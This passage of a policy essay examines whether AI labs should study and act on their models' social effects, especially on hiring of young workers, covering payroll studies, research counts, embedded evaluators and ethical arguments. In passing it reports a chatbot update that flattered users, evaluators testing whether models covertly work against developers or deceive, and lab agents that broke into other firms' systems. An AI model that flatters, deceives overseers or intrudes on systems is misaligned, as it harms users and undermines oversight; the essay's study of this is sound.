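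That update also shows that a worse result on the new tests does not always prevent a release. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change that made unacceptable answers three times as common. The score for emotional reliance also fell, from 98.9% to 96.1%, but OpenAI did not count that change as significant. It released the model anyway because a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers on these subjects, and it promised to investigate why the trial and the simulations gave different results.

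OpenAI had again trusted live results over a warning from its other checks. The decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because this time the company checked the live trial for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction. It also published the bad score, so outsiders could question its judgment. Even so, a bad score on a standard test does not necessarily block a release.

### Why jobs are harder to test

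A social effect can influence a release decision once there is a test for it and someone with the authority to act on the result. OpenAI had neither for flattery in April 2025. The team that worked on ChatGPT's tone noticed something wrong but could only advise, and the researchers who studied emotional reliance had no role in the launch.

OpenAI has a chief economist and uses GDPval to test how well models do professional work, but it has no definition of failure for employment effects. Its policy can describe an unacceptable answer to a lonely user, such as one that encourages them to give up their friends. There is no equivalent in bookkeeping, where customers are paying for a model that scores well.

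Evidence about hiring also takes longer to arrive. OpenAI's staff needed one weekend of messages and complaints to see that the April update had gone wrong. To study hiring, a lab could offer a new office agent to a random half of its business customers first and compare their recruitment with that of the other half. This experiment would be much better than any the labs have published, but it would take many months. It would also miss the effects on workers at other firms that lost business to the customers with the agent.

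A lab can observe emotional harm only partly. The release test checks what the model writes, not whether people become lonelier, and Phang and colleagues warned that some effects of repeated use "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone". They needed a month-long trial with questionnaires to study such effects. Transcripts are even less useful for studying effects on employment.

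Mistakes are also harder to undo. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and most people could carry on as before. If OpenAI withdrew an office agent after a year, firms that had closed their bookkeeping departments would be unlikely to hire everyone back.

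## What companies publish and what outsiders can find out

Outsiders can understand the mistakes behind the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to explain them. To study most other effects of AI, they have to rely on what the labs publish, find their own data, or get permission to work inside a lab.

### Counting research papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies study, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The team added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

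They sorted the papers in three steps:

1. A keyword search of titles and abstracts picked out papers with words such as "safety", "bias", "risk" or "testing". This removed about half.
2. An OpenAI language model judged whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.
3. The model put each of those papers into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy and governance, the safety of AI agents, and risks after release.

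A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About a sixth of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with about an eighth of the universities'.

The companies' safety work has increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, and universities now do most of the research on bias. The companies' choices influence other researchers, who cited company papers 119,845 times and university papers 78,858 times, even though universities published more than twice as many papers.

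Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for eight subjects that matter once people are using a model.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and addictive features | 6 | 16 |
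| Advertising, marketing and recruitment | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Together these subjects account for 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6%. The rows add up to slightly more, perhaps because some papers matched two searches. The eight subjects do not include employment or wages. A paper on falling recruitment might have matched the keyword "hiring", but it would then have been grouped with papers on advertising.

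Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of models in use. They blame commercial incentives, including fear of lawsuits, and the view that the model itself is the main source of danger and that unlikely catastrophes should take priority over everyday harm.

### What the count leaves out

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on topics like making models faster. The universities' 6% is not much higher, so any neglect extends to researchers with no product to sell. The companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to hallucinations and other errors as the universities did.

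The keyword search also missed relevant work. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but OpenAI published its study of emotional use with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, the last month of the count. The search terms included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "loneliness" or "emotional", so the search could easily overlook such a study. The language model's sorting is also uncertain. It put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment, and Strauss and colleagues don't report checking its decisions against those of human readers.

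More basically, papers show only what a company has published, which may differ from what it has studied. The count excludes system cards, where OpenAI now reports its tests for emotional reliance. It also excludes research that companies keep to themselves, and OpenAI's critics accuse it of withholding bad economic news. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, though its researchers may also have been busier with products.

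No comparable count seems to have appeared since. A new one would probably find much more on employment, because after March 2025 Anthropic founded its institute and OpenAI published most of its reports on jobs. Some gaps in company data have also narrowed. Strauss and colleagues objected that Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations covered people using its app but not businesses that build on its models. Later editions of the Anthropic Economic Index cover both.

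The complaint about outsiders' access still applies, however many reports the labs publish. A company has records of what people asked its models, how the models answered and what went wrong, while outsiders see the summaries the company chooses to release.

### Payroll records and the 19% gap

Researchers can study hiring without a lab's permission. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

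The records include each worker's age, pay and, in most cases, job title, but not whether anyone at the firm uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimated workers' exposure to AI from their occupations. They used published ratings of how far a language model could take over each task in an occupation, and divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

They then compared workers of the same age in different occupations, starting in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

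The 19% mostly measures how far young workers' employment in more exposed jobs diverged from that in less exposed jobs, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. It does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds as a whole fell by only about 2%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

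The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Anthropic's economists heard about this pattern in interviews.

Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed jobs. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind expects AI's impact to appear in wages before it appears in employment, but so far these records suggest the opposite. However, base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are also the most exposed.

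### Could something else explain the gap?

Critics pushed back immediately when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One objection was that higher US interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, might have reduced hiring in the same occupations. Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggested a dataset for testing this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it.

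The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records going back to 2018. Each adjustment compares occupations that are similar in the characteristic it is named for.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
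| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. A slump in the technology industry doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap remains after excluding computer occupations or technology firms.

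Education is a much stronger alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically significant. This may be because something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates, who happen to work in exposed occupations. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

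The data can't fully separate the effects of AI exposure from those of college education, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. But among occupations that employ few graduates, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them. This difference is hard to explain by a problem with college education alone.

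The pandemic could also have distorted the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people could do many of those jobs from home. Compared with the least exposed fifth, the most exposed gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by late 2022, but the remaining 17 took these occupations well below their position before the pandemic.

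The most serious doubt about the study is whether ADP's customers resemble the rest of the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the study period, although including them gives similar results.

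Hiring of young people into exposed jobs has clearly slowed at these firms. The effect across the United States may be much smaller than 19%, and nobody yet knows how much of it AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators rather than estimates of cause and effect.

### Evidence from Europe

Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also concluded that labour markets had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring and entry rather than by displacing existing workers.

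The French Treasury (DG Trésor) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

Surveys of employers give mixed results. The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that euro area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, while construction and trade firms showed no clear pattern. Genre and Parpais, also at the Banque de France, describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in which employers expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

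Both could be right, since a growing firm may buy more AI and still need fewer people than it would without AI. But these are expectations, and a manager who plans to expand can't know how many people the firm would have hired without AI. Records of actual hiring are better evidence, even when people dispute what caused hiring to change.

### What needs lab data and what needs payroll data

Payroll records can show whether employers hired fewer 23-year-olds, and tax records can show whether people changed employers or became self-employed, but a lab's own data can show neither.

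Only an AI lab knows which tasks a particular firm's staff have delegated to its model, when they started, and whether they still correct the results. A payroll company's records on a bookkeeping department look the same whether the staff use AI to check a few formulas or to prepare the accounts.

To find out whether a firm hired fewer juniors because a model was doing their work, a researcher needs records of both AI use and employment at that firm. Brookings notes that several prominent studies combine measures of AI exposure or use with employment data, but these studies match the two by occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which distinguishes requests in which a person hands Claude a task from those in which Claude helps the person do it.

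The results suggest a link between automation and weaker employment among young workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks to Claude, but showed no similar decline where Claude mostly helped people do the tasks themselves. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation above average in automation, a moderate difference, than in the average occupation. This difference was steadily smaller for older workers.

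But matching by occupation gives all bookkeepers the same exposure score, even if one firm has Claude do its accounts and another has never bought any AI. If only the second firm cut bookkeepers, and did so because it was losing customers, the study would still count those cuts as a decline in an exposed occupation.

Even records linked by firm would not fully solve the problem. Firms that adopt AI may already differ from the rest, as critics of the Ramp and Revelio Labs study pointed out, and some may stop hiring before their AI usage changes because of what they expect AI to do. But linked records would show whether the hiring slowdown happened at the firms that handed the work to AI.

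### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outsiders see much more of their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

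METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI signed up four assessors in November. The table compares what each evaluator examines.

| Evaluator | Lab | Subject | Access |
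|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Internal tools, much as staff have |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Alignment, safeguards and attempts to make models misbehave | Details still to be settled |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
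| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Model internals |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models and selected tests |

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

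Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it warns readers that its access is not "employee-level". Sam Altman had promised that kind of access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes AI safety researchers who say the programme falls far short.

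None of these remits covers jobs, wages, elections or people's relationships. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, but Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect a manipulative model and won't measure how such a model affects voters or lonely users. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which indicates that it expects METR to study those risks.

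METR could probably do some economic research if a lab asked for it, since it employs Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025. Accenture might have even more to contribute. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and its consultants must often see which jobs a client stops filling. But Anthropic has assigned Accenture to test models, and the firm earns money by installing AI, which gives it reasons to avoid bad news about employment.

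Assessors have narrow remits because of how the labs define safety. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) puts the security of frontier models and the protection of young people under "Safety", and workforce changes under a separate heading, "AI resilience". An assessor whom OpenAI hires to check safety therefore has no reason to examine how AI affects workers such as bookkeepers.

Assessors who spend six weeks reviewing tests for deception are unlikely to come across a missed effect on hiring, even though OpenAI wrote that access should help them "identify risks we may have missed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The evaluators are also working on urgent problems. Both labs' agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already examined the risk of misaligned agents inside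 four large developers.

### Opening usage data to researchers

Strauss and colleagues propose a system of access modelled on the reporting of financial trades. For high-risk uses of AI, companies would provide three streams of data through a secure connection:

- logs of what happened in the system, altered to protect people's privacy;
- technical traces of how the system produced its answers;
- a record of each model's version, training methods and known limitations.

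University researchers with verified identities would get limited samples. Accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers acting in good faith would have some protection from lawsuits.

Such a system could reveal biased answers or signs that a chatbot encourages compulsive use. Strauss and colleagues compare it to the rule that banks must report suspicious transactions, which also protects those who report. But banks must keep the existence of these reports secret, so the rule is a good precedent for informing regulators but a poor one for informing the public.

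Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing usage data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and employees paste in their companies' confidential documents. Removing names is often not enough, since a conversation that mentions a rare disease and a small town may still identify the person.

Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any published result can depend on one person. If two datasets differ only in whether they include you, the probability of publishing any particular result may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so including you changes the probability very little.

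Researchers can meet this limit by adding random noise. For a simple count of people at ε = 0.1, a standard method changes the total by 10 on average. That is trivial in a count of 20,000 young bookkeepers who use a model for their accounts, but it is a quarter of the total in a county with only 40. Protecting privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups, such as new recruits in a single occupation and region, where a fall in hiring may appear first.

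Noisy logs would also be useless for matching a lab's customers to payroll records, which requires each firm's identity. A statistical agency could receive the lab's logs and the payroll records, match them in a secure facility and publish only totals, so neither the lab nor the payroll company would see the other's data. But business customers would have to accept that a government agency would receive records of their AI use, and some would surely object.

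Companies also cite trade secrecy. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Those are good reasons to protect the details of how it builds Claude, but a labour economist needs to know which firms use the model and for what, not how it was built. Competitors would also want that information, and investors could trade on early signs of rising or falling use, so researchers would need strict rules about who sees the data and when.

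Such rules can work. ADP, which holds salary data on millions of people, gives Stanford economists anonymised records, though it has less to fear from their findings than an AI company would. Anthropic and OpenAI now give outsiders access to unreleased models, which are surely among their most valuable secrets. Anthropic could offer a few independent labour economists the same terms as METR, including the ban on a company veto. The economists would still see only the lab's part of the evidence until someone matched it with payroll or tax records.

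## Should builders leave these questions to others? The arguments

If independent economists got a lab's records and could match them with payroll data, they would notice and measure a fall in hiring far better than anyone can now. Someone would still have to decide what to do about the model, and someone would have to help the people who lost out. In the interview studies, many developers thought dealing with such harms was someone else's job. That could be an evasion or a sensible division of labour, and the answer may differ for each of the four tasks of noticing, measuring, deciding and repairing.

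### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official had contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance that was not due to carelessness. He rejected two common solutions. One is to blame whoever holds the highest office, but that person may have had little to do with the decision. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which treats the clerk and the minister alike.

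The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. In a software company, no one person may make all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, the program depends on other people's programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware instead. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends this to machine learning. One group defines the task and collects the data, and another chooses the type of model. Developers then train many versions and pick the "best" by some measure, and another group monitors how it performs in use. A bias could enter at any of these stages and grow in the later ones. Cooper and colleagues still think people can trace such harms with enough technical work.

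Tracing is less helpful for job losses. In Nissenbaum's account, someone is to blame only if their faulty action caused the harm. Investigators can look for such a fault when a model denies loans to the wrong people. But if a model keeps accounts well and ten thousand firms each hire one fewer junior employee, investigators could reconstruct every decision and find no mistake.

For a harm like this, assigning tasks in advance makes more sense than looking for a culprit afterwards. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, call for a concrete division of labour for this reason. In the failures they describe, engineers concentrate on the quality and safety of one product and may expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to assess its wider effects. The company may have hired social scientists to do this, but only as advisers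 "without real say". Every task then appears to be assigned, but nobody who sees a problem has the power to act on it.

### Expertise

The most familiar argument for leaving social effects to others is that engineers are not economists.

1. Judging how a model will affect jobs, politics or relationships takes training in economics or another social science.
2. Most builders do not have that training.
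3. People who make such judgments without it often get them wrong.
4. So builders should leave these judgments to people who have it.

A well-known example of the third premise dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in the mid-2020s. How many radiologists a hospital needs also depends on the demand for scans, the law, and the other work radiologists do.

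Schiff and colleagues give a subtler case. An engineer who wants a sentencing tool to be fair might choose a mathematical definition of fairness and apply it carefully. But that definition doesn't account for a judge who trusts the tool too much or too little, or who cares more about second chances than about accurate prediction.

Economists, on the other hand, often don't know what the technology can do. OpenAI's April 2026 report on jobs, for example, relied on 2023 ratings of AI's abilities. Schiff and colleagues also find that social scientists tend to make proposals that are too vague for engineers to use or that involve changing the whole economy. If builders leave the subject entirely to these experts, these experts will study outdated models.

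A defender of the split can reply that builders need only supply the facts, just as a chemist tells a doctor what is in a drug and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. This seems right, but it would require builders to tell economists what the next model can do while there is still time to use the information, and builders don't clearly have that duty now. Builders can also notice a worrying effect without training in economics, as the engineer who watched the garment workers on video did.

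Expertise is therefore a good reason to let economists measure AI's effects, but a poor guide to who should decide whether those effects are acceptable. An economist may be able to estimate that an office agent will put 40,000 people out of work and make accounting 20% cheaper, but has no special authority to say whether the lower prices are worth the lost jobs.

### Legitimacy

Many people would say the same about the lab.

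1. Whether cheaper services are worth the loss of some people's jobs is a question about who should gain and who should lose.
2. In a democracy, elected governments should settle questions of that kind.
3. Nobody elected the staff of a frontier lab.
4. So a lab should not hold back or redesign a model in order to protect particular workers.

Some lab employees hold a similar view about the pace of AI development. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wants democratic processes rather than individual labs to set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes about Dario Amodei and asks whether anyone should allow the AI industry to police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Such suspicion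 would be just as reasonable if a lab delayed an office agent "to protect clerks", because the delay might instead protect sales of an older product.

But releasing a model also affects who gains and who loses. A lab that launches a bookkeeping agent helps employers and hurts some bookkeepers, and voters didn't approve that either. Labs that followed this argument could not act to benefit workers, but would still be free to act against their interests.

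The usual reply is that society has already approved ordinary competition. Spreadsheet makers did not ask parliament for permission, although their products changed many clerks' work. Employment, tax and benefits laws set the terms on which companies may sell labour-saving products, and a lab that follows those terms is not imposing its own idea of fairness on anyone.

This is a reasonable defence of selling the product but a much weaker one of keeping quiet about it, because lawmakers can hardly have accepted a change they didn't know was coming. Wolfe makes this point about AI progress, arguing that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Anyone who wants governments to decide about jobs should therefore want labs to tell governments early what they expect. A lab can also take modest steps that leave the choice open, such as giving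 a labour ministry three months' notice of a launch.

### Unpredictability

Labs might answer that they have nothing reliable to tell.

1. A model's effects on society depend on how employers, governments and users respond to it.
2. Builders can't predict those responses.
3. People are to blame only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen.
4. So builders are not to blame for a model's social effects.

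Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, strongly support the first premise, though they do not use it to excuse anyone. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

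Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. People who consider only the AI will expect cures too soon, and those who consider only the trials may conclude that little will change. Kapoor and colleagues want people to also ask whether trials could safely be made quicker.

The same AI office agent could replace the staff of bookkeeping departments within a year in one country and take ten years in another, where the law requires a qualified person to sign the accounts. If institutions matter this much, the people who run them matter too, and most of them work outside the labs. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which plans to study labour-market disruption among other subjects. They consider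 society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Still, a builder can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its size. It can't know whether an agent will put 5,000 or 500,000 bookkeepers out of work, but a company that advertises an agent for doing accounts can foresee that some firms may hire fewer accountants. After Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that job losses were unforeseeable.

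Builders could fairly respond that such forecasts are too rough to act on. More than a year after Amodei's forecast, his own head of economics had found no significant effect on the US labour market. If a lab had withdrawn its products because of the forecast, it would have deprived people of useful tools in order to prevent something that might not happen.

Uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about decisions before launch and to measure more afterwards, since nobody can rely on a forecast. OpenAI did not foresee how badly its model would flatter people after the April 2025 update, but it was watching closely enough to find out in a weekend.

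### Competition

The last of the four arguments is the one that lab leaders use most.

1. If one lab holds back a model, employers can buy a similar one from a competitor.
2. So the lab's restraint does little for workers.
3. The lab loses customers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry develops.
4. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that achieves almost nothing.
5. So any restraint should come from rules that bind every lab.

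Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory. In this invented version, two labs each have a powerful but risky model and must either launch it now or wait a year. Higher numbers are better for the lab.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
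| **Lab A launches** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by launching whether B waits (4 against 3) or launches (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both launch and get 2. Both would have preferred to wait and get 3, which an enforceable agreement would let them do.

This fits a danger that threatens the labs themselves, such as a model they can't control. It fits job losses less well, because the harm falls mainly on other people. If both labs launch an office agent, each might get a payoff of 3 from the sales, compared with 2 if both wait. Neither would then want to wait, together or separately, and they would have no reason to seek an agreement. A lab that says competition prevents it from protecting workers might not protect them even without competition.

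### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Employees and leaders of the labs have asked for help with the coordination problem, so their requests show which dangers they most want to slow down for. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. Mowshowitz puts the number of signatories at 1,224 and reprints the text.

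The letter's signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They note that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

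The letter does not mention jobs, wages or the economy. It refers to "emerging risks" and to strengthening oversight, which could include almost anything. Vague wording makes it easier for people with different worries to sign. But the signatories are asking for tools to control the pace of AI research, which would not directly affect how fast employers replace staff with models they can already buy.

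The signatories also made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures in Mowshowitz's post based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Amodei came closer to the subject in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which named "serious economic disruption" as one of AI's risks, along with loss of control and misuse. He proposed evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. None of these steps deals specifically with employment. That month a group of state lawmakers also called on labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing, but their statement concerns the risk of catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

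Amodei's proposals of 30 November are more detailed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, a newsletter article:

- labs would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use;
- government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a training run;
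- outside evaluators would work inside the labs, as bank examiners work inside banks;
- a speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint;
- a qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

None of the five principles is about jobs. Anthropic published its proposals on jobs in June in its Economic Policy Framework, alongside a separate framework for regulating frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company has divided its requests to governments much as it divides its staff. A week after the five principles appeared, Amodei made his remark about slowing deployment because of the risks to employment.

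A slowdown for safety reasons might also help workers. Amodei wrote in September that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation. That time could be used to reform unemployment insurance. But the delays proposed so far are short. Under the law Amodei wants, Parekh reports, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas a bookkeeper needs several years to retrain as a nurse. And if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adapt slowly, much of the disruption may come from employers learning to use existing models, which a pause in frontier development would not affect.

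### Can one lab's restraint change anything?

Anthropic's recent conduct weakens the competition argument because it shows that a leading lab can give up some of its lead when it thinks the reason is good enough. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had forced the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

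Amodei also argues that good practices spread. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. OpenAI announced embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which fits this account, although Altman had already promised them and the White House had encouraged them. If restraint can spread this way, the second premise is too pessimistic.

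A lab could reply that it delayed training to protect itself as well as others. Stolen weights would be a disaster for Anthropic. But a delay to help bookkeepers would also help Anthropic's competitors, and shareholders might reasonably ask why the company was paying for it.

Labs would also have trouble agreeing to delay office agents together. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. A government could authorise a delay to protect workers, but a private agreement between labs would closely resemble a cartel.

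The competition argument is therefore a fairly good reason not to expect a single lab to hold back a useful product to protect jobs, but it doesn't apply to publishing what the lab knows. If Anthropic reports that its customers are hiring fewer graduates, students can use that information even if no other lab publishes anything.

### Builders know first: Collingridge's dilemma

People who oppose the split often start from timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet see why they should. By the time its harms are obvious, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose worst problem, according to a British royal commission in the early 1900s, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

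Builders work on a model while it is still easy to change. They are the first to know that it can do a bookkeeper's work, and at that point the lab can still alter its price, its launch date or the way it shares a task with a person. Economists who wait for employment statistics will know much more about the effects, but by then there will be much less they can do about them. If builders leave the subject to others, it will be too late to make the easiest changes.

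The obvious problem with this argument is the other half of the dilemma. Builders can act early, but like the royal commission, they don't know what to do. A lab that redesigned its agent in 2026 to prevent the harms it imagined might well have focused on a minor problem, as the commission did with dust.

Collingridge recognised this and advised people to make decisions they could correct later, by keeping the technology flexible and watching for mistakes, rather than try to forecast better. A lab can follow this advice to some extent. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but can't recall one whose weights it has published. It can also release an office agent in stages, provided it checks its customers' hiring before many firms have reorganised.

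Because builders know first, they have a strong duty to pay attention and report what they notice. This also justifies giving them some part in decisions about timing and design, though a smaller one than supporters of this argument might hope.

### Those who profit should help to pay

Another argument is that companies profiting from a harmful change should bear some of the cost of repairing the harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Jason Kwon's message to OpenAI staff about taking agency for outcomes suggests something similar.

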